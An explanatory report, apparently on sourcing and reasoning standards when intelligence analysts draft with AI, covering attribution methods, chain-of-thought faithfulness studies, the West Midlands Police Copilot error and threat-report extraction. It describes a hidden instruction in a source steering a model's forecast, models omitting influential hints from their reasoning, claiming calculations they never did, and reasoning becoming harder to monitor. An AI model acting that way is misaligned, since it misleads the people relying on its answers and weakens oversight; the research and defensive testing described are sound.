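2. Calculate the probability of the original sentence with each subset, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
3. Find weights that predict the log-odds from which sources are present.

For the port, the prediction has this form, where each v is 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is not:

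> log-odds ≈ b + w_A·v_A + w_B·v_B + … + w_F·v_F

Each weight is that document's influence score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a sentence usually depends on only a few sources, and it means few samples are needed. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

About a quarter of the random subsets omit both B and C, so they reveal the collapse of sentence 2. An ordinary linear fit to the four combinations of B and C gives B a weight of about 1.7 and C about 1.6, whereas removing them one at a time would have given 0.10 and 0.05. A's effect on sentence 1 is about 3.4. But a sum of weights can't show that either B or C alone is enough. It also can't show that C is a copy, because two independent reports of the same departure would produce the same scores.

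#### What a small drop means

Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed that ContextCite's scores predict the effect of removing sources better than several alternatives, including the model's attention to each source. Predicting that effect is different from identifying where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite on claims from one model, after establishing the claims' origins by changing dates. It scored 0.507 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

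A model may be able to produce a claim without a document and still use the document when it has one. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that this model could produce with no documents at all. When they changed the passages, the model followed the changed passages on 191 of those claims. So the fall from 0.62 to 0.60 shows that the model did not need document D, but it does not show that the model ignored D. Here, D could hardly be the source of the claim that the insurance was lost, because it reports only a review.

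When the content of the cited document, D, doesn't show whether it produced the claim, an analyst can edit D and run the model again. If the edited D says that the insurers renewed the policy and the model still writes that the operator lost its insurance, D did not determine that claim. This test also works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, because the analyst needs only the new draft.

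Removing documents can also reveal which uncited ones influenced an answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited only the two right documents out of ten. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. Counting a changed citation as influence is a lenient standard, but the case suggests that documents E and F may have influenced the port warning even though it never mentions them.

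When testing a judgment, the analyst should remove earlier sentences of the draft as well as source documents, because the software scores each sentence with the earlier ones in place. Removing document A might barely affect the forecast about winter, because sentence 1 already repeats what A reports. If the forecast became much less likely without sentence 3, it would rest partly on the insurance claim in that sentence, even though it cites A and B.

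### Asking the model where it got the claim

Asking the model what information it used would be much easier. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions and a user's suggested answer to each, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion present but at most once in four tries without it.

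Nine of the models disclosed influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini disclosed them in 71% of cases, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding figures were 55% and 23%. Fine-tuning four small open models on examples labelled by the removal test raised their accuracy, averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, to between 0.85 and 0.90. The best frontier model scored 0.66, and guessing scores 0.50. On a wider range of information, one of the fine-tuned models still got about one statement in six wrong.

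Despite these poor results, a model may still have some information about its sources. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models read a one-sentence document, answer a question, and then say whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Just before that last question, the researchers edited the state that a model stores as it reads. The reply never changed when they replaced the stored document, but it always changed when they replaced the stored question and answer with those from a run that had used a different document, even though the words were identical. So the models were drawing on something left over from answering, not simply rereading the document. However, the researchers kept only runs where the model's first reply was the expected one, so the experiment doesn't show how often such replies are right. The leftover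 state might also record that a suitable document was available, not that the model used it.

### Tracing a claim to training data

If the insurance claim came from training memory, its source is somewhere in the training data. Researchers look for it by matching text or by estimating influence.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's answers to text in its training data. It works for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public and contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, and shows up to ten documents for each. Because the data is sorted in advance, the search takes only about four and a half seconds on average.

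As Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn, a match does not show that the document influenced the answer. The phrase "the operator has lost its insurance" could appear in an old article about a different port. The model might instead have learned the fact from twenty pages that worded it differently, and none of those pages would match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in code, where OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first for longer snippets after somebody renamed the variables.

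Influence functions address the causal question by estimating how an answer would change if a particular training document had counted for more or less. They use gradients, which record how each document pushed the model's parameters during training. Running them over trillions of tokens takes too much computation, but *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied a refined version to a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of data. This version was the best method for finding documents that influenced the model's answers, but BM25, the formula that ranks passages by shared words, was better at finding documents that stated the fact.

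The documents that state a fact are therefore often different from those that lead a model to repeat it, though the two sets overlapped more as models and their training data grew. This difference affects how researchers score methods for tracing facts to training data. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark it uses gives credit for finding examples that express the same fact.

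An analyst with a commercial model usually can't use either approach, because the developer keeps the training data private. Even with access, a match would only be a lead. The analyst would still have to open the article, check its date and author, and cite it like any other source.

### Does origin matter if the support holds?

An analyst could fairly reply that none of this is needed. The harbour master's log is evidence that dredging stopped, however it came to be consulted. Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it. A reader who finds the entry for 3 May in document A has a reason to believe sentence 1, even if the model produced the sentence from memory. It would be a mistake to delete a well-supported sentence for that reason.

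This argument is right for a single factual sentence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a citation corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it identifies the statement's cause. A reader who only wants to know whether dredging stopped needs a corroborative citation. But analysts also need to count sources, correct errors and defend against deception, and a corroborative citation is not enough for those tasks.

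**Counting confirmations.** Suppose an analyst has one report that the operator has lost its insurance, mentions it in the prompt, and the model agrees. If the model was only repeating her, its agreement adds no evidence, just as document C adds none to document B. She can test this by running the question again without the suggestion. Checking support can't settle it, because the model's sentence and its supporting passages could be identical whether or not it was repeating her. Even if the model still agrees, it may have learned the claim from the same news story her report drew on, and she can't find out. She should therefore treat agreement from training memory as a reason to look for a source, not as a confirmation.

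**Withdrawing a source.** If the port authority retracts its log, a search of the citations finds sentences 1 and 4. Someone who cares only about support can recheck those two against the remaining documents. This works for sentence 1 but misses any claim that A influenced without being cited. Rechecking also fails if the agency withdraws document B, because sentence 2 still cites C, which still supports it. Removing B alone would not reveal the problem either, since the probability only falls from 0.75 to 0.73. The agency has to remove B and its copies together, so it must already know which documents are copies.

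**Detecting planted material.** An adversary could hide a line in document F telling any AI system to report that the port will stay shut until winter. The model might obey but cite A and B instead. A reader who checked the citations would never open F, but a removal test covers every document in the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions and used ContextCite to rank the sources by influence. It ranked the planted text first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. ContextCite is much less useful against an ordinary false report, because a persuasive lie and an honest report can have equally high scores. An adversary might also use the right phrase to get a document cited, since four copied words can attract a citation.

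Most sentences in a finished product therefore need no test of origin. Which ones do depends on how somebody means to use them:

| Use of the claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Believing one factual sentence | Check support, then the source's credibility |
| Counting the model's agreement as confirmation | Run the question again without the suggestion or report, and look for a shared origin |
| Relying on a judgment | Remove documents and earlier sentences to see what it depends on, then examine the assumptions |
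| Keeping a claim after a source is withdrawn | Remove the source and its copies together, then recheck support |
| Using documents an adversary could have written | Rank every document by influence, including the uncited ones |
| Using a claim that no supplied document supports | Find a source or delete the claim, whatever a removal test shows |

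## Does a model's stated reasoning show how it reached a judgment?

Sentence 4 of the port warning is a forecast about winter, so nobody can check it by looking for it in a source. To learn what the forecast is based on, an analyst may instead read the reasoning the model wrote before giving it. That helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer.

In experiments since 2023, models have repeatedly omitted from their stated reasoning something that changed their answer. They do this most often when they can use the influence without reasoning through any steps, as with a user's remark about the answer he hopes for.

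### What an analyst can read

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem in steps before giving its final answer. For sentence 4, the model might write that dredging has stopped, silt will fill the channel, and large ships need a deep channel, so the port will probably not reopen before winter. Developers have trained some models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought because their answers then tend to be better.

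Written reasoning can help a model reach a judgment, because later steps can use earlier results. But the text doesn't show the calculations inside the model that produce each token. A model can reach "not before winter" in those calculations and then write steps that lead to it, and the text would look the same as if the steps had produced the judgment.

Many users never see the full chain of reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the access that AI companies offered, according to their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI gave users summaries of the reasoning and its token count, but not the full text. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and the default for its Fable and Mythos models was nothing. A summary can omit the most important part of the reasoning. If the full chain for sentence 4 included "the user seems to expect a long closure"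 and the summary mentioned only dredging and shipping, the analyst would have no reason to suspect that her own prompt had influenced the judgment.

She can also ask the model for an explanation afterwards. The model then writes new text, with its own answer now part of the input, and the explanation may have little to do with how it reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One calculation estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A reader would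 have had no reason to doubt the answer or the explanation, because the answer was right and the explanation described a valid way of adding.

Even so, researchers often treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought regarded them as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

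### Planting a hint

The standard experiment plants an influence and then looks for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it mentions the hint.

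*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is an early test of this question. The writer nostalgebraist outlines its design in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). The researchers built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. This feature changed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it. If the answers depended only on the written reasoning, similar reasoning should have led to the same answer. It did not, so the feature must have affected the answers in a way the explanations left out.

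Those models wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models. They counted a chain of reasoning as faithful only if it mentioned the hint that had changed the answer, and often it did not.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that the standard is too strict because it counts an incomplete account as a false one. A model's answer comes from a very large number of simultaneous calculations, and any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. They applied other tests to chains that had failed the hint test, and in some models more than half of these chains passed. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were given more computation for answering.

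One alternative is to alter the reasoning itself. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded steps, then checked whether the answer changed. If the port model still forecast a closure after someone changed "dredging has stopped" to "dredging has resumed", that step did not determine the forecast. A chain can pass this test and fail the hint test, because the written steps and an unmentioned hint can both affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that faithfulness also varies with the task, so one figure can't describe a model's faithfulness.

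Zaman and Srivastava's objection is a fair point about what "unfaithful" means. It is less reassuring to an analyst, because the stated reasoning in these experiments omitted the item that changed the answer. She needs to know whether wording her request differently would have changed the forecast, even if she doesn't need an account of every calculation.

Anthropic's researchers inspected Claude's internal calculations and compared them with the reasoning it wrote down. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, although the researchers found no trace of one. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted figure. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the intermediate step it wrote down did match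 one inside the model. This kind of inspection is far too slow for checking a warning. Inspecting a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the model's calculations.

### Contradictions without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models on ordinary factual questions. This addresses the possible objection that planted hints are artificial and that models behave better when nobody is trying to mislead them. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse each other, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

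Researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. The same reasoning leads to yes when the question is whether the salt flat is south of the river, but the model answered no to that question too in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example the researchers published, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so only someone who reads both can see that the model changed its standard.

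The researchers collected ten answers to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one question than on the other, and if its mistakes fitted a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rates were low:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
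| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 0.04% |

Newer models have replaced all of these. The 0.04% figure also doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning was faithful. The test detects only influences strong enough to make a model contradict itself, so a model that always favoured the same conclusion for the same unstated reason would pass.

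The contradictions may also have an innocent cause, because rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out in general. But in the typical model with enough cases to analyse, the two chains in 18% of the unfaithful pairs contained the same facts but different arguments, so differences in recall can't explain those contradictions.

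The same study found a subtler fault when researchers gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students. Some correct answers rested on plainly illogical steps, though the reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than the others. In one proof, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the model's written reasoning contained no such examination. A model drafting the port warning could likewise write that it had reviewed documents E and F and found nothing relevant, and an analyst shouldn't take that statement as proof of a review.

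Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting an answer than for confirming it. A bad step in the model's reasoning about the port gives the analyst a reason to distrust the forecast. If there are no bad steps, she knows that a good argument exists, but not whether the model relied on it.

### The case for reading the reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest reply to the hint experiments. It proposes treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a confession. People who multiply two long numbers on paper write out the steps because they need them to get the answer. Similarly, a model can be expected to reveal its reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing, but it has no need to when the task is easy.

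The hints in the earlier experiments were all easy. A model can use the remark about the Stanford professor without writing anything down, so METR sees no strong reason to expect the chain of thought to mention it. METR tested this idea by making hints harder. It wrote 131 hints, including some that hid the answer in a sum or a brainteaser, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The earlier experiments had used multiple-choice questions, but the answers to these problems were whole numbers that a model could hardly guess, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the hint. METR also measured how often each model could work out a hint without written reasoning.

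METR examined 21,272 runs with hints that the models needed writing to work out, and found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint. METR also had another model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without the original prompt, and decide whether the first model had used a hint. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on easy hints, which the reasoning often didn't mention. Reasoning can reveal an influence without mentioning it, for instance by jumping from a failed attempt to a correct answer.

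This is strong evidence that written reasoning is worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than monitoring its actions and answers alone. Nostalgebraist adds that other methods of explaining models also have faithfulness problems and produce less expressive explanations. An agency that ignored chains of thought because they are sometimes unfaithful would lose its most readable evidence of how a model reached a judgment.

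METR's figures apply less well to sourcing than to catching misbehaviour because of how METR defines faithfulness. In one of its illustrations, the hint is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful under its relaxed definition because the reasoning shows every step of the calculation, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know where the information came from. Under a stricter definition, which required the model to mention the hint, METR found that models were not reliably faithful even when the hints were hard.

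METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models take the hints. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time. The detector also had an easier job than an analyst would, because it was separating real attempts at a mathematics problem from answers to problems the model couldn't solve, where the working shows a gap. Even at the accuracy it reached on this easier task, many of its alarms could be false. If 20 of 1,000 drafts had taken their conclusion from a hint, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 37 of the other 980, so roughly two in three alarms would be false.

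The more recent *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (which steps it took). METR's evidence is stronger on process than on influence. As the paper's title indicates, a reader can miss what they are looking for even when the model needs to write its reasoning down.

### Is the reasoning becoming less informative?

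METR's argument depends on tasks being too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and fewer tasks are that hard as models improve. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems with no written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows when instructed to.

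Wang and colleagues found that a model gets better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning as basic training achieves its goal of improving the model's text prediction. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. A model's control over its reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both signs imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

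The finding on control is less reassuring than OpenAI's earlier work. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their chains of thought, and that additional training after the basic stage reduced that control. The November result shows that the protection this lack of control provides depends on how developers train a model.

Released models show signs of this change. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The UK AI Security Institute also tested unreleased models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,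 draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that are better at predicting text tend to do more reasoning without writing it down, and wants every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models.

Developers might be able to train models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had previously become harder to monitor. For sourcing, though, the reward has a gap because it doesn't distinguish reasoning that led to a forecast from reasoning written to fit one. A chain that ends "so the port will stay shut until winter" is highly informative about the forecast in either case.

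### When the prompt gives away the answer

Suppose the analyst behind the port warning had written: "The commander expects the port to stay shut until winter. Using documents A to F, write a four-sentence warning." Like the remark about the Stanford professor, the remark about the commander contains an answer from somebody with authority and takes no working out, so METR's reassuring result for hard hints does not apply to it. The detector's success with easy hints may not carry over either. When a model gives the right answer to a problem it can't solve, there is a visible gap in its reasoning, but a model can always find some argument for a closure until winter. Arcuschin and colleagues note that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect in questions of judgment because several arguments may be valid.

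The analyst knows that the commander's expectation is in her prompt, and she can test whether it affected the forecast by running the hint experiment herself. In an invented example, 6 of 20 drafts forecast a closure until winter when the prompt is neutral, and 17 of 20 do when it includes the commander's expectation. If including the expectation never stops the model from making that forecast, about 6 of the 17 drafts would have made it anyway, and about 11 (65%) made it because of the expectation.

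All 17 chains of thought might discuss dredging, silt and survey ships without mentioning the commander. Even a careful reader could not tell from one of them whether it belonged to the 6 or the 11. Asking the model would probably not help much either, because most of the models that Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested rarely disclosed a suggestion that had changed their answer.

The commander would then receive his own expectation back with two citations attached, and might take it for confirmation.

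### Do people do any better?

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out the NIST principle that an explanation should correctly reflect how a system produced its output. It calls this explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but gave an inaccurate explanation of how it did so. The principle allows explanations to leave out detail, so a short account of the port forecast could still be accurate. It would fail if it attributed the forecast to the dredging when the commander's expectation had decided the matter.

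Phillips and colleagues also conclude that people do not reliably meet the standard. The best-known case against human introspection is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of psychological experiments. People sometimes don't notice something that influenced their response, or notice it without realizing that it influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Phillips and colleagues describe later experiments on "choice blindness", which found that people will give reasons for choices they never made.

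Psychologists have disputed how far this goes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that participants in their experiments may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Others have defended what people say aloud while working on a problem as evidence of their thinking. Such remarks are closer to a model's chain of thought than to an explanation requested afterwards. Even on the more generous view of self-reports, an analyst may be wrong when she tells her manager that the dredging convinced her.

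It would therefore be unfair to reject a model's reasoning for failing a test that human analysts also fail. But analysts differ from a model in two ways that matter. An analyst who heard the commander's view at a meeting can remember the meeting, and a colleague who was there can ask her about it. Analysts also lean in different directions, so a reviewer has some chance of noticing when one of them favours long closures. If forty analysts draft with the same model, the same unstated lean can enter forty products and look like agreement.

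### An argument to check, or a history of the thought?

How much this matters under ICD 203 depends on whether the directive requires analysts to give an argument that readers can check or a true account of how they reached the judgment.

Most of the wording in the standards suggests that stated reasoning is meant to be an argument for the judgment. Analysts must reason coherently, state their assumptions and acknowledge contrary information, and a reviewer can look for all of these in the text. No standard requires analysts to report which idea came to them first. An analyst who guessed that the port would stay shut and later worked out a sound case for it has done nothing wrong.

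If an analyst needs only an argument for the judgment, a model's written reasoning becomes much more useful, because she can use it even if it doesn't faithfully show how the model reached that judgment. She can treat the reasoning as a draft and check each step against the evidence, as she would a single factual sentence. She can compare the dredging with document A and the ships with document B, and check whether the channel really silts up by winter.

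A model's stated reasoning can also leave out steps. A model forecasting a closure can write a chain of true statements and omit document F, which may report that dredgers are returning in June. The analyst wouldn't find document F by checking each statement, so she has to read the unused documents or look for the best case against the forecast.

Selection also changes how much a persuasive argument should move a reader. Suppose that a model with a neutral prompt produces a persuasive case for closure 80% of the time when the port will stay shut, and 20% of the time when it won't. The argument is four times as likely if the port will stay shut, so it should move a reader from even odds to 80%. If someone instead prompts the model to argue for closure, it might produce a persuasive case 95% of the time when the port will stay shut and 90% of the time when it won't. The same argument should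 then move the reader only to about 51%. Readers can't tell from the text alone which figure applies, but they can make a fair guess if they also see the prompt.

The objectivity standard in ICD 203 concerns how a judgment was reached. A warning that started from the commander's expectation might be clear, logical and well sourced and still violate that standard. The written argument would not reveal the violation, but a reviewer might detect it by comparing drafts generated from neutral and leading prompts.

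IALEIA's rule that police analysts must document their reasoning goes further than ICD 203. Pasting the model's chain of thought into the file would not satisfy the rule, because the rule applies to the analyst's decision and the chain may not show even how the model reached the forecast. The analyst can record what she checked, which assumption she found weakest, and why she accepted the forecast anyway.

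An agency that applied NIST's principle to its drafting tools, as McMahon recommends, would require more than ICD 203 does. Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes test whether its explanation of how it computed a sum like 36 + 59 is accurate, but an analyst currently can't guarantee, even by asking the model, that its explanation of a forecast about a port is accurate.

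## Where does the link from claim to source break in practice?

A claim can lose its source in other places besides an AI model. Before a commander reads a claim about a port, it may have passed through a data reseller, a search tool, a summary, an editor and an office that removes classified details. Sourcing can be dropped or changed at each step.

### From the reseller to the reader

In another version of the port example, the claim about insurance does begin with a document. A trade newsletter reports on 2 May that insurers are reviewing the operator's cover. A data company buys the newsletter, puts the item into a feed and sells it under its own name. The analyst's search tool finds the item in that feed and again in a rival company's. It misses the newsletter's 6 May follow-up, which reports that the insurers renewed the policy, because the follow-up uses the name of the operator's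 parent company.

A model summarises the two items in one sentence, "the operator has reportedly lost its insurance", with two citations. An editor who wants a shorter warning deletes "reportedly" and moves the sentence to the top, but leaves the citations in the third paragraph. An official then removes the source notes so that the agency can share the warning with an allied navy. A month later the navy's report mentions the lost insurance, and the analyst who wrote the warning cites that report as confirmation.

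Nobody in this chain lied. Each step has its own way of failing, and most leave a sign.

| Stage | Failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Lost origin: the seller's name replaces the author's | The citation gives a feed or platform but no author or date of first publication |
| Retrieval | Incomplete search: the tool misses a correction or a newer version | A search under another name or spelling finds a later document |
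| Summary | Lost qualifier: a possibility becomes a fact | The summary is more certain or more specific than the source |
| Merging | False corroboration, or a composite that no source reported | The sources share odd wording, a figure or a mistake, or none of them contains the whole sentence |
| Human editing | Stranded citation: the words change and the note does not | The sentence is newer than its note, or has moved away from it |
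| Removal of source details | Hidden dependence: readers can't see what a claim rests on | A confident sentence has no source description, and nobody with access has vouched for it |
| Reuse | Circular reporting: the text returns as evidence for itself | The "new" report is later than the first one and adds no detail of its own |

A reader with only the finished warning could notice few of these signs. Most appear when someone compares two versions of a text, so an agency that keeps only the final version can't look for them.

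Officials have good reasons to remove source details from reports, since an informant's life may depend on it. But removing them can make one source look like several. If three allied services each receive a version of one informant's report without those details, and each later passes the story back, the agency that recruited the informant may count three confirmations of what he originally told it.

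### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, had to assess the risk of a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. It advised the city council's safety advisory group. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets, the option the police preferred. After heavy public criticism, the group agreed to reconsider, and its chair asked for the evidence in writing. In a report dated 23 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

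The error had been made seven weeks earlier. Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced it in a letter to MPs. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The manager emailed Copilot's answer that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for tactics, who noted it in his plan. On 17 September the manager repeated it at the operation's first strategy meeting, and from there it reached the report.

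By late October the match had appeared in an email, a plan, a briefing and a report. An officer who saw it in all four might have taken the repetition for confirmation, although all four mentions came from one search. Another officer had searched Google for the same information, but nobody seems to have taken a minute to look up West Ham's results for that date.

The force had an intelligence unit whose job included validating such material. Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that some of the report's contents had bypassed the unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the safety group also accepted the police recommendation on so little evidence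 that it had to ask for more afterwards.

#### How it came out

The Sunday Times obtained the report and asked Dutch police about its account of violence in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. The police did not recognise parts of the account. MPs then asked about the West Ham match. On 1 December Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. But one of Cooke's interviewees told the inspectors that it came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

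Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, four months after it happened. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticised his lack of curiosity about a point MPs had already raised with him. It had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not tell him about it at first. If the September email had named the tool beside the claim, as a US analyst would be expected to do under ICS 206-01, anyone who read it could have given MPs the right answer.

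#### What the inspectors found

The invented match was probably the least harmful of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. The other seven concern Amsterdam, and most make Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous than the evidence supported.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
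| The fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentions one reported assault on one driver |
| Over 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The first row shows how a figure can change from one document to the next. The force's records of its conversation with the Dutch commanders give about 2,000 officers, as does a letter from the police to the safety group on 10 October. Two weeks later, the report gave 5,000. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford told MPs that the number was a "professional assumption". Either way, a reader who compared the letter with the report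 would have seen the number more than double with no new source to explain it.

Nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch told the force. The two sides met by video on 1 October and did not record the meeting. The British officer who attended took notes by hand, wrote them up in an email eight days later and did not keep the originals.

How much of the damage Copilot did is also uncertain. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query too, but it did not publish enough for an outsider to tell which. Cooke stresses confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. The two explanations are compatible. Officers who expected trouble from Maccabi's supporters had little reason to doubt a search result that described it, even though the force had reviewed official Dutch reports that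 contradicted several of the claims.

The safety group gave its advice a week before it received the written report, and Cooke found that the oral briefings it relied on were mostly accurate, so it would be wrong to conclude that an AI error got the supporters banned. He also accepted that the match carried a high risk, and found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation. But he thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made that recommendation. The group also meant to use the written report to make a completely new decision.

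The report then became a source itself. One officer told the inspectors that the force took its main media messages from the report. The report also contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have removed before sharing it, and somebody leaked the report to the press.

The IOPC, the police conduct watchdog, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

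The inspectorate's final report followed in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around intelligence that staff produce with AI, and that members of safety groups declare their use of AI and have a person verify its output. Both recommendations are sensible, but to declare the use of AI in the October report, its author would have needed to know where a sentence in his own plan from seven weeks earlier had come from.

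### Models that read threat reports

Cyber threat intelligence deals with who attacks computer networks and how. Security companies publish long reports on individual attacks, and analysts extract the name of the attacking group, the software flaws it exploited and the way it got in. Analysts increasingly give this work to language models.

Early results looked excellent, with precision between 83% and 89%, but those tests used passages of about 18 to 106 words. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) used 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words. The study gave each report to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all since replaced, and compared their answers with a hand-checked answer key. Precision falls when a model lists wrong items, and recall falls when it misses right ones.

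| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
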